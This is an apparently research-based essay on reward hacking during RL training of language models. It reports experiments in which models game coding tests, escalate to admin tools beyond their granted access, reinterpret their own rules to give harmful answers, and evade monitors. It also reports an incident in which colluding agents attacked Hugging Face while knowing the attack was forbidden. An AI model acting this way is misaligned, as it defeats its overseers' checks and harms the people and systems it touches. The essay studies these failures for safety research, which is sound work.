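Even when screening used perfect labels, the model still hacked in four of the ten seeds. Wong and colleagues counted a rollout as a hack only if it replaced the test function and its solution was wrong. A rollout that replaced the function but solved the problem kept its full reward, so the model learned to replace the function more often. For power-seeking behavior, the equivalent mistake would be to flag the use of an admin credential only when the resulting fix is bad.

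### Easier problems

The average honest success rate hides differences between problems. GRPO compares rollouts of the same problem. On a problem the model never solves, honest work earns only the 0.5 points for code that compiles. With the simulated 90% accurate detector, false alarms reduce that to 0.2 on average, while hacking still earns 0.8. *Steering RL Training* therefore recommends a penalty large enough to push the expected reward for hacking below what most wrong answers earn. One of its three runs with a 90% accurate detector learned to hack.

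Wong and colleagues therefore tried easier training problems. The model could initially solve 20% of the standard set, and they built two other sets of which it could initially solve 38% and 49%. Without any detector, all ten runs hacked on the hardest set and six did on the easiest. On the easiest set, hacking also began about 70 steps later, and the models that did hack kept somewhat more of their coding ability.

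Extending the easiest runs from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems weren't just delaying the hacks. The payoff condition alone doesn't explain this, because an unpenalized hack still earned 3.5, compared with about 2.0 for honest work. The four honest runs may have settled on real solutions before sampling enough hacks for the updates to reinforce.

### Medical answers and biographies

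Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. They lowered the threshold for flagging a rollout, replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening.

In the medical environment, both detectors reduced the rate of agreeing with patients' mistakes by more than 22 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. The new threshold raised the share of hacks that the probe caught from 18% to 75%, but the probe then also flagged 48% of the acceptable answers. Such errors do less harm with screening than with a penalty, because screening only removes a wrongly flagged answer's influence on the update, while a penalty pushes the model away from good answers.

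In the biography environment, the improved judge cut the rate of invented facts by 86 points, while the original made no difference. Even after the changes, the probe cut the rate by only 9 points. It caught 68% of invented facts in the data that Wong and colleagues used to build it, but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

These improvements relied on knowing the hack in advance, since Wong and colleagues used examples from each environment to choose the thresholds. Each environment had a single known loophole, and they tested only one small model. They report that no method fully stopped hacking without some loss of performance.

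### HACKTRACE: a penalty that held

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results in *HACKTRACE*, where they trained a probe on a much larger collection of hacks. They gathered 173,561 coding attempts by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and had a judge label each attempt that could plausibly be a hack. The labels recorded whether the model had tried a shortcut, even if the shortcut failed. Including failed shortcuts mattered because probes trained only on successful exploits were often worse than chance at recognizing attempts when the tests were editable.

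Jiang and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, subtracting $\lambda$ times the probe's score (between 0 and 1) from the reward. Without the penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions were cheats. With $\lambda$ at 2 or 10, that share was 1–5%, and honest passes rose from 5–8% of attempts to 27–32%.

Weaker penalties gave worse results, as the payoff condition predicts. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a hack that the probe recognizes with full confidence still earns 0.5, more than an honest attempt earns on average. After 120 steps, 81% of passing solutions were cheats, about the same as with no penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the share was 30% after 120 steps and fell to zero with further training.

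A detector based on the words in the solution failed even with $\lambda = 10$. By step 240, its score for ranking cheats above honest solutions had dropped from 0.96 to 0.14, where 0.5 is chance, and cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions. Jiang and colleagues ran their probe on these solutions without letting it affect the reward, and it flagged 96% of the cheats.

The probe had several advantages that a developer may not have. Like the in-domain probe of Wong and colleagues, it was trained on the same model's hacks in the same environment. Those hacks were easy to collect because the model was prompted to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Training lasted at most 360 steps, and nobody has tested whether the probe would keep working in longer training or catch unfamiliar hacks.

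Neither team included environments with credentials or service accounts, so there is no direct evidence on how well detectors would limit power-seeking behavior. In the bug-fix example, a detector could penalize the service account on its first appearance, before a developer discovers it and adds it to the list. This benefit lasts only if training can't find a shortcut that the detector regularly misses. The relevant figure is therefore the lowest detection rate among the shortcuts the policy tries, which can be far below the average on known hacks. A developer can look for such shortcuts with a second detector that never affects the reward. The second detector should probably work differently from the first, because the judges lost accuracy together, while the probe caught the cheats that the word-based detector missed.

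## How far avoidance learned from penalized examples extends

A detector's misses would matter less if penalizing the shortcuts it catches also taught the policy to avoid the ones it misses. In the bug-fix example, a policy that lost reward for using the admin credential might also avoid the service account, even though the developer never listed it. Stuart Armstrong suggested that designers might be able to deliberately train policies to generalize in this way.

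### Armstrong's vases

In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, Armstrong imagines a cleaning robot that rushes through its work and knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and later a red one, and the designers add another patch each time. Armstrong instead proposes treating the patches as examples from which the robot learns what general behavior they are meant to prevent. Even the first patch requires some learning, because the ban has to hold in every room and in every kind of light.

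His harder case has four patches with little in common: don't break vases, don't vacuum the cat, don't use bleach on paintings, and don't obey a drunk person's orders. He asks whether enough patches like these could teach an AI a restriction nobody wrote, such as not imprisoning small children. He leaves the question open, and worries that the AI might learn to manipulate the human instead.

One commenter on the post gave a reason to hope that a network penalized for breaking vases of certain colors will learn not to break any vase. Neural networks that memorize specific examples tend to be more complex than networks that generalize, and gradient descent has to move the parameters further to reach them. Training therefore tends to find something close to the simplest rule that fits the examples. If naming a color takes 4 bits, a rule that lists three forbidden colors is 12 bits longer than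 a rule against breaking any vase. A learner that halves its confidence in a rule for each extra bit would favor the general rule by a factor of 4,096.

Another commenter replied that this argument fails when the unwanted rule is the simpler one. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that they come from the button, which gives the AI a reason to take control of the button. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case of the same problem, in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right end of the level and learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

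The bug-fix list has a similar weakness, since several rules fit its two entries. The simplest may be "avoid files with *test* in their path and accounts with *admin* in their name". The policy can follow this rule by checking names alone, but to follow a rule against disabling the check on the fix, it must work out what each action does.

A third commenter thought the vase story was unrealistic for a system with human-level understanding, because a child whose grandfather shouts at him for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that he may break the others. But the child already knows why the vase matters, so the general rule is also the easiest one for him to find.

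### What a full reward for an unlisted shortcut teaches

Armstrong's robot has no evidence about green vases, but a policy trained on outcome reward minus a listed penalty does get evidence about unlisted shortcuts, because each one that passes the tests earns full reward. The rule "break no vases" fits three penalties but not a full score for breaking a green vase. After such scores, the simplest rule that fits all of them may be the developer's list exactly as written.

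Avoidance therefore has to spread to the unlisted shortcut and last while that shortcut earns reward. In the worked example with two shortcuts, making the unpenalized one ten times rarer at the start delayed its takeover by about a third. Avoidance that spread this much would look impressive in an evaluation but would only postpone the problem in a long training run.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gives some evidence that general good conduct may not last under reward. The experimenters gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, character training based on assigned rules in one version and on values in another. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that it could hack. The character training did not prevent the model from learning to hack, as measured on held-out problems whose tests contradict the task, so that only a cheat can pass.

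Avoidance that fails during training could still be useful after deployment. Once training ends, nothing reinforces using the service account, so a policy that has become less likely to use it should stay that way. Most experiments on transfer measure this case, since they test the trained model without further updates.

### Four distances of transfer

Avoidance can extend over four distances, shown below with what the policy would have to avoid at each.

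| Distance | Armstrong's robot, after a penalty for breaking a white vase | The coding agent, after a penalty for editing one project's test files |
|---|---|---|
| New instances | Breaking a white vase in another room | Editing another project's test files |
| New actions of the same kind | Breaking a green vase | Changing what the tests import |
| New kinds of violation | Vacuuming the cat | Using the admin credential |
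| New environments | Breaking a vase on a ship | Rewriting the approval rules in an accounting system |

These distances can't be strictly ranked, because a new environment can also involve a new action or a new kind of violation. The nearest unblocked strategy problem is mainly about new actions that commit the same kind of violation in the same container. A developer who later deploys the agent on other people's computers also needs avoidance to extend to new environments.

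Avoidance extends most easily to new instances of the penalized behavior. In Ward and colleagues' experiment on Countdown-Code, the penalized hack disappeared on every puzzle, but the policy switched to an unpenalized hack of the same kind in the same two files. Either the avoidance never spread to the new hack, or the reward for that hack outweighed the avoidance.

### A penalty that carried over to other benchmarks

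The Countdown-Code penalty is more encouraging because it also reduced cheating on HumanEval, a different environment where the model cheated by hardcoding the visible test answers instead of rewriting a test file. Khalifa and colleagues showed the model up to three test cases for each problem and hid the rest. A small language model judged which solutions were hacks, and its agreement with human labels ranged from moderate to substantial.

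The same happened on LeetCodeDataset, a harder set of problems. As the training penalty increased, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests fell 79%, from 0.14 to 0.03, even though training had never penalized this behavior.

The rewards support the suspicion that the penalty mainly limited how much cheating the model learned. Even under the largest penalty, a hack that passed earned 0.25 and an honest attempt that failed earned nothing, so cheating was still the better choice on a puzzle the model couldn't solve. The penalty taught the model that a real solution earns more reward than a hack, which is weaker than teaching it not to hack.

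If an incomplete list had replaced Countdown-Code's complete check, some hacks on the puzzle would still have earned full reward, and the habit behind them could have spread to the other benchmarks in the same way.

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested a wider gap between the penalized behavior and the behavior measured afterward. They trained language models on a series of environments that rewarded gaming, beginning with mild forms such as flattery, and then checked whether the models would tamper with their own reward. Retraining the models not to game the early environments made tampering less common but didn't eliminate it, so avoidance did extend to a more serious violation. As in Countdown-Code, though, the models had first learned to game, so the retraining may have removed part of a learned habit without creating a new restraint.

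### Refusing harmful requests does not teach restraint with access

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of whether learned avoidance of power-seeking transfers across kinds of violation. Its benchmark, ToolPrivBench, has 544 simulated scenarios in eight areas, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary request and six tools. Three are standard, and three have more privilege than the task needs, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a high-privilege tool.

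The main measure is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a high-privilege tool within five turns while it still has a standard tool to try. Across eleven models, this over-privileged use ranged from under 10% for models such as Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. Six models exceeded 30%.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether existing safety training reduces this behavior. They trained two models with AgentAlign, a method that uses synthetic multi-step examples to teach agents to refuse harmful tasks. They measured harmful behavior on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of malicious requests.

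| Model | Harm score, before → after | Refusals, before → after | Over-privileged tool use, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4 → 10.5 | 0% → 79.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9 → 6.7 | 21.6% → 85.8% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

The harm score fell by 84% in both models. Over-privileged use fell by only 9% in one model and rose by 20% (10.3 percentage points) in the other. With 544 scenarios, the standard error of such a difference is about 3 points, so the rise is probably not sampling noise, though it comes from a single trained model.

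A likely reason is that AgentHarm's requests are themselves malicious, so an agent can do well by judging the request. ToolPrivBench's requests are harmless, such as enrolling a student who has met all the prerequisites, and the violation lies in how the agent carries them out. Checking whether the user wants something bad will not detect these violations.

AgentAlign used examples of good behavior instead of penalties, so the result doesn't directly show what penalizing a list of behaviors would do. It does show that training can greatly reduce one kind of violation while barely reducing excess access, so a low harm score isn't evidence of general restraint.

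### Escalation after a failure

ToolPrivBench also tests how agents react to temporary errors. The first call to each standard tool fails, for example with a lost connection, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The high-privilege tools work on the first call. Many agents switch to a high-privilege tool instead of retrying the standard one.

GPT-5.2 used a high-privilege tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one standard tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. These counts imply that its chance of escalating rose with each failed tool, from about 1% to 2.4% and then to at least 6.6%. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B tried to enroll a student through the normal tool and got an error asking it to retry. It then used an administrative tool that bypassed the enrollment rules, and reported success.

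The same pressure exists in the bug-fix example, where an agent may use the service account only after its honest attempts have failed. A policy might avoid the account on easy tasks, where the account is not needed, and still use it on hard ones. Tests on tasks the agent can easily solve will therefore overstate how far the avoidance extends.

### Training against excess privilege directly

Yang and colleagues next trained three small models on the behavior itself. The models first learned from 1,994 worked examples that compared the privileges of the available tools and treated temporary errors as a reason to retry. Reinforcement learning with GRPO followed, using 1,199 other scenarios and a reward that is, apart from small adjustments for length and efficiency:

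$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent completes the task with standard tools only} \\ 0.3 & \text{if it tries every standard tool before escalating} \\ -1 & \text{if it escalates earlier} \\ 0.1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The experimenters label which tools in each scenario carry excess privilege. Unlike the developer's list, this penalty applies to different tools in each scenario, so memorizing the forbidden tools from one doesn't help in the next. This variety resembles Armstrong's proposal to teach a general restriction through many different patches.

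Training reduced over-privileged tool use in Qwen3-8B from 64.9% to 27.0% on the benchmark, whose scenarios didn't overlap with the training set. After training, the rate was 39.7% in Qwen3-4B and 18.9% in a version of that model that reasons before acting. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed. An instruction in the prompt to prefer low-privilege tools helped less than training, and its effect weakened after failed calls.

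These results are the best evidence that avoidance of excess privilege can extend to new actions of the same kind, but the penalties did not produce them alone. When Yang and colleagues trained the reasoning model without the worked examples, its reward fell to near zero and stayed there because it rarely found a successful route.

The test scenarios follow the same design as the training scenarios. In both, a standard tool fails once and then works, and no task needs the high-privilege tools. A policy that had learned only to call the same tool twice, or only to avoid tools with suspicious names, would get a perfect score. Although the experimenters kept the tool descriptions neutral, names such as admin_force_entry_tool and cms_admin_override_field_write reveal which tools are high-privilege. To distinguish these rules from an understanding of privilege, a test would need bland names and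 some tasks where escalation is justified.

### Tool names and consequences

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested how tool names affect models that already had safety training from their developers. In each scenario, the agent has an approved tool and a forbidden one, and is told that either can complete the task. Its instructions name the forbidden tool and describe the harm that using it would cause. The approved tool always returns an error that is clearly not the agent's fault. Until the agent uses the forbidden tool, it gets up to twelve messages that apply increasing pressure, such as a closer deadline or an offer of more influence. The score is the share of scenarios in which it ever uses the forbidden tool.

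The experimenters then gave the forbidden tool a harmless-sounding name and kept its function and the warnings the same. For example, force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access became enable_direct_log_access_mode.

| Model | Used the forbidden tool, harmful-sounding name | Used the forbidden tool, harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 47.1% |
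| OpenAI o4-mini | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Renaming the forbidden tools was enough to roughly quadruple misuse in the three models that had seemed safest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's misuse was already higher and had less room to rise, so its small increase doesn't mean that it paid more attention to consequences. The models understood the rules. When the experimenters asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, the models said no in more than 99% of cases.

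Names therefore account for much of the avoidance, but probably not all of it. With the harmless name, o3 still left the forbidden tool alone in about 60% of scenarios, and the warnings may be the reason. Sehwag and colleagues varied the names but not the described consequences, so their results can't show how much the consequences mattered. The training of these commercial and open models is also unknown, so nobody can trace the pattern to particular penalties.

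The scores also varied by kind of violation. Under the harmful-sounding names, o4-mini misused 4.3% of the biosecurity tools and 31.3% of the cybersecurity tools. Claude Sonnet 4 scored worst in self-proliferation, at 21.2%, compared with 3.7% in biosecurity. Self-proliferation is the category closest to power-seeking, because it includes acquiring resources and dominating other agents. Sehwag and colleagues suggest that safety training may not have covered such behavior explicitly. If so, the effect of training on more familiar dangers hasn't fully extended to it.

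For the developer with the two-entry list, a penalty on using the admin credential could teach the policy to avoid credentials with "admin" in their names. The service account may have a name like "build-runner", which would not trigger that avoidance.

### Whether avoidance spreads as easily as hacking

Hacking itself can spread to types of exploit that were absent from training. *Investigating reward hacking*, a report from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 of the types, then tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, both GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B found about 35% of them. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Both models had learned how to hack, but only GPT-OSS had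 become much more inclined to do it unasked.

In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 exploit types and tested it on 10 others. The model came to use all 10 new types at least sometimes, though two stayed below a rate of 10%. The researchers caution that the training and test problems were very similar in style and format. All were programming questions with a hint about the exploit.

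Training a model to hack in one way can also lead it to hack in others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to game coding tests, and its rate of agreeing with users' mistaken objections rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training a model to agree with users raised its rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found that hacking spread only partially in two larger models. After training on hackable coding tasks, they cheated in a chess evaluation but sometimes ignored shortcuts that seemed obvious to the experimenters.

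Avoidance learned from penalties should spread roughly as far as behavior learned from rewards, since both spread through the parameters that two shortcuts share. This symmetry breaks down over a whole training run, because a rewarded behavior becomes more common and produces more updates, while a penalized one disappears. In the worked example, shortcut A appears about 250 times as often over the first 15 units of training time when it is rewarded as when it is penalized. Each of those rollouts can also change behaviors related to A.

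Hacking and avoidance also have different standards for success. Hacking has spread if the model can use any new exploit, but avoidance has to cover every exploit the policy might sample, because training will reinforce any it misses. A model that exploits 25% of unfamiliar problems therefore shows substantial spread of hacking, but avoiding 75% of unfamiliar shortcuts still leaves many exploits for training to reinforce.

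A detector can keep flagging a shortcut that the policy hasn't learned to avoid, and some detectors extend to new kinds of gaming. Beigi and colleagues trained a classifier on the internal activations of the model that assigns rewards, and used it to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. Without a classifier, the policy gamed the coding tests at a rate of 61.3%. A classifier trained on agreement with users' mistakes lowered this to 48.2%, and one trained on overlong answers lowered it to 51.6%. A classifier trained on code gaming itself lowered it to 19.6%, so the other two achieved roughly a quarter to a third of that reduction.

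EleutherAI's follow-up suggests that avoidance might spread furthest once a model hacks deliberately. The researchers searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass" in rollouts that ended in a hack. Early in training, 35 of 56 such rollouts contained none of these words, and the hacks looked accidental. Later, only 32 of 192 had none. Accidental hacks may have little in common, so a penalty for one would barely affect the others. Once many hacks start from the same deliberate search for a way around the test, a penalty could weaken all of them through that shared step. But in OpenAI's experiment on chains of thought, a model penalized at this stage could stop writing down its plans and continue to hack.

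## Using the model's existing concept of cheating to forbid a whole category

When a developer penalizes shortcuts one at a time, the policy has to work out what they have in common. The developer could instead name the common feature in a category-level prohibition, which bans a general kind of act, such as cheating or unauthorized access. In the bug-fix example, the developer would replace the two-entry list with an instruction not to cheat or use access that the task didn't grant, then train the model to follow it.

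### Why one instruction might be enough

The case for optimism has four premises:

- Language models already know what cheating and unauthorized access are, because they have read a great deal of text about both.
- Training can attach a prohibition to that knowledge, so that the model avoids whatever it recognizes as cheating.
- The model recognizes actions that nobody listed, such as changing what the tests import.
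- The avoidance lasts even while the outcome reward pays for cheating.

Good evidence supports the first premise. The models in PropensityBench knew that the tools they misused were forbidden, and Wu and Tang's shortcut direction picked out coding hacks even though it came from sentences unrelated to code. Judges that apply a general description of cheating also depend on this knowledge.

This weakens Yudkowsky's claim that no short instruction can convey the class of bad options, because an instruction only has to pick out a concept the model already has. Picking one concept out of a million takes about 20 bits, however long a full definition would be. But the developer gets the model's version of the concept, with a boundary that nobody chose or inspected.

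The other premises are less secure because an agent can have the concept and still break the rule. It may fail to apply the concept, for example by treating the service account as one more tool. Or it may recognize that the account is out of bounds and use it anyway. A clearer description of cheating can help only in the first case.

### How a general prohibition changes the odds

A simple model shows how a category-level prohibition differs from a list. Let the probability of option $i$ be

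$$p_i \;\propto\; e^{\,u_i - w\,c_i}$$

Here $c_i$ is a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly the model recognizes the option as cheating, $w$ is how strongly it avoids what it recognizes as cheating, and $u_i$ covers everything else that makes the option more or less likely. Penalizing a list of actions lowers $u_i$ for those actions. Forbidding the whole category raises $w$, which makes every recognized form of cheating less likely, including forms the developer never thought of.

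Suppose training raises $w$ by 5. The table uses invented values of $c_i$ and starts each shortcut at 0.1% of rollouts, like shortcut B in the earlier worked example. Without the prohibition, each shortcut would overtake honest work at a training time of 10.6.

| Unlisted shortcut | Recognition $c_i$ | How much rarer it becomes | When it overtakes honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what the tests import | 0.8 | 55 times | 16.8 |
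| Use the service account | 0.4 | 7 times | 13.7 |
| Recover the published fix | 0.2 | 3 times | 12.1 |

The prohibition affects all three shortcuts at once, but unevenly. The shortcut the model is least likely to classify as cheating remains the most common and is the first to become dominant.

The outcome reward also works against the prohibition. When an altered import passes the tests, the update can make it more likely by raising $u_i$, which strengthens only that habit. It can also lower $c_i$, so that the model stops regarding the act as cheating, or lower $w$, so that the model cares less about cheating in general. A lower $w$ makes every other kind of cheating more likely too. The log-probability of the act changes with $w$ at a rate of about $-c_i$, so rewarding an act weakens the general prohibition most when the model clearly recognizes the act as cheating. A real network has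 no single number for any of these quantities, but experiments have found behavior that resembles a fall in $c_i$ and behavior that resembles a fall in $w$.

### Rewarding an act that the model regards as wrong

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found something like a fall in $w$. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), they gave a model knowledge of reward hacking strategies, through training documents or the prompt, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training. The model learned to hack, and it also began to misbehave in ways no environment had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chat, but the misbehavior persisted in agentic tasks.

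The experimenters then told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, a method known as inoculation prompting. The model still learned to hack, but most of the broader misbehavior disappeared. The environments still rewarded the same shortcuts, so the difference came from how the model understood hacking. In the simple model, permission brings $c_i$ close to zero, so a rewarded hack has little effect on $w$.

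This supports the optimistic case because it suggests that updates can act on a general concept of wrongdoing as well as on particular commands. A penalty might spread through the same concept, but the experiment didn't test this. The developer of the bug-fix agent also wants to reduce the hacking itself, and inoculation prompting didn't do that.

Hacking also doesn't always spread to other misbehavior. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger trained models to hack and found that egregious misalignment elsewhere stayed at or below 0.5%. They cite a 2026 study by Jose and Stastny in which training documents that framed hacking as acceptable failed to prevent broader misalignment once a model had learned to hack. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model that passes ordinary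 tests might still misbehave when a trigger is present.

### Training on written principles

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested a category-level prohibition more directly in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's reasoning models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. Covert action includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly on a test. On 26 held-out evaluations, which differed from the training tasks, o3's rate of covert action fell from 13% to 0.4%.

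Memorizing a list of acts would not easily explain a drop this large on unfamiliar tests. However, the models often noted in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and Schoen and colleagues showed that this awareness itself reduced covert action, so it may account for part of the drop.

The remaining 0.4% matters if training continues and rewards it. It is four times the starting rate of shortcut B, and under the redistribution formula, a shortcut that starts at 0.4% and earns full reward overtakes honest work at about 8.5. Khursheed and colleagues cite the same study as finding that the restraint weakened only slightly under further training on capabilities, but they note that this training didn't reward the opposite behavior.

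### Explaining the reasons for a rule

A model might apply a rule more widely if it also learns why the rule exists. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested this with fictional scenarios in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, misbehaved in 22% of these scenarios.

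The experimenters first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the assistant always declined to misbehave. This reduced the rate of misbehavior only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as one to operate openly and within established rules, and removed the instructions before training. The assistant still declined, but its responses reasoned more about ethics and values. Training on the best set of these responses reduced the rate to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%. Both kinds of training data showed the right action in scenarios like the test, so most of the gain came from the added reasoning.

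Training on about 3 million tokens of an unrelated kind of data worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of the scenarios. In this data, a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the assistant for advice, so the assistant never has to act. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude compared each response with the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave, and rewrote the response to fit. Without this step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

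Good conduct carried over from chat advice to the decisions of an autonomous agent, even though the two are very different. Training on the scenarios themselves generalized less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. This suggests that the bug-fix agent would learn less from examples of leaving the admin credential alone than from examples that explain why an agent shouldn't take access it wasn't given.

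The training data also had to somewhat resemble the settings where the rule would apply. Anthropic's earlier safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools. Adding unneeded tool definitions and more varied system prompts made the model's behavior in the agentic scenarios improve faster. The model's sense of its own identity also mattered. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a research sabotage scenario when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude, so a prohibition that depends on the model's character may weaken when a harness gives the agent a different identity.

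In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the rules they are meant to follow. According to Khursheed and colleagues, the models showed less policy misuse when the specification explained the values behind its rules than when it gave only the rules. Policy misuse means that a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them, which is a failure to apply a concept it has.

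Neither result shows that a model would keep following an explained rule if training rewarded breaking it. Li and colleagues measured policy misuse on fixed evaluations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from their constitutional training persisted through reinforcement learning, but the environments they used for it target harmlessness. They say they don't believe their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to hack in environments that encourage hacking.

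### A general rule under a reward for breaking it

Khursheed and colleagues tested this situation by writing three short constitutions for gpt-oss-20b. All three contained the same five rules, including one against gaming evaluations and one against helping anyone cause serious harm. The rule on evaluations forbids satisfying a test, metric or grader without genuinely doing the task, "even when the proxy permits it and nobody would notice". Two more rules set arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for American companies, because these make it easy to check whether the training worked.

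The constitutions differed in the reason they gave for their rules. The first gave none, the second said the rules bind the model because its constitution assigns them, and the third derived the other rules from loyalty to America. Training used synthetic documents about the model's constitution, then example answers, and finally reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the rules.

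Afterward the models almost always picked the right cheese, and they gamed simple written tasks less often than the original model. In one task, a user asks for a troubleshooting guide and says that more solutions will earn a better rating. But the rule didn't change how the models wrote code, even before anything rewarded hacking. They hacked about as often as the original on Impossible-SWEbench, a set of repository bug fixes that an agent can pass only by cheating.

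The experimenters then trained the original model and the models with the last two constitutions on coding environments where hacking earned reward. Each run had 50 steps, with 40 tasks per step and 8 attempts per task, for a total of 16,000 rollouts. The table shows hack rates on Impossible-LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose tests contradict the task.

| Model | After training on hackable environments | After training on bug fixes with protected tests |
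|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b (3% before) | 38% | not run |
| Rules that the constitution assigns | 52% | 0.5% |
| Rules that follow from a value | 13% | 6.4% |

The gap between 52% and 13% is within the variation that Khursheed and colleagues report between repeat runs of the same training, so it doesn't show that explaining the rules helped. The right-hand column is more informative. It covers training in which the environment restored the tests before grading, so editing them earned nothing, and the same models hacked much less.

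The experimenters also tried to reinforce the rules during training on the hackable environments. About a quarter of the tokens in each step came from questions about the constitution, including some about not gaming a metric, and the judge rewarded answers that followed it. On the written tasks, which were single-turn conversations like the constitution questions, the models hacked 24% to 26% of the time, compared with 37% when ordinary chat replaced those questions. Hacking on the impossible coding tasks didn't fall. Such questions may do little to stop an agent from cheating when cheating earns it reward.

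### Arguing that the rule does not apply

A separate experiment by Khursheed and colleagues shows how a model can retain a rule but stop following it. They rewarded models for answering harmful requests that a rewriting tool had turned into mathematical problems, and penalized them for answering the same requests in plain form. The original model's rate of harmful answers to rewritten requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models reached 60% after 60 steps, and by 120 steps their rate was close to the original model's.

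The character-trained models' slower start seems to come from their low initial rate of harmful answers, 1.4% or less, and not from resistance to the reward. In 60 steps, the odds of a harmful answer (its probability divided by the probability of any other answer) grew about 50-fold in the original model and at least 100-fold in the character-trained ones. The redistribution formula predicts this delay for a behavior that is only rarer at the start. The low initial rate didn't depend on the rule against harm, since a model trained on a constitution without that rule started just as low. It reached 59%, within the range of the models that had the rule.

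In the character-trained models, 92% of harmful answers came after reasoning that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% in the original model, which often just treated the request as an optimization problem. One model's reasoning classed a question about using stolen credit cards as acceptable because the crime was non-violent. Another's described an improvised blade as a small weapon, which gave the study its title.

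In terms of the simple model, this looks like a fall in $c_i$. The models still mentioned their rules, but interpreted them so that they didn't cover the rewarded act. Putting the full constitution in the prompt reduced harmful answers in all 12 runs that tested it, but most of the effect of the reward remained. Explaining the reasons behind the rules made no consistent difference, although Li and colleagues had found that explanations reduce this kind of reinterpretation. The reward for breaking the rules may explain why the results differ.

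This reasoning is visible, so a monitor could look for a model arguing that its own rules don't apply. But in the coding experiment, on Impossible-SWEbench, three language-model monitors caught fewer of the character-trained models' hacks than of the original model's. The gap mostly disappeared on the 70 tasks that every model hacked, so it came mainly from the character-trained models hacking on tasks where cheating was harder to spot, not from hiding their hacks better on the same task.

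These experiments favored the reward over the rule. Every coding environment was hackable, and the setup that directly rewarded compliance with harmful requests was deliberately artificial. The experimenters used one small model and trained it on each constitution once. A larger model with more thorough character training might follow its rules for longer in an environment where few tasks reward cheating. Still, the results contradict the premise that a prohibition will hold merely because the model has learned it as a general rule.

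### Recognizing a violation and committing it anyway

An agent can also break a rule without reinterpreting it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other but found a way to exchange messages. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they searched together for a way to fool the scoring program. About 700 joined the attack, hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

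METR found that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. A clearer definition of unauthorized access would not have stopped them, since they had already classified the act correctly. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, so we can't tell from the incident whether reward weakened an earlier prohibition or the prohibition was never strong enough to outweigh the goal.

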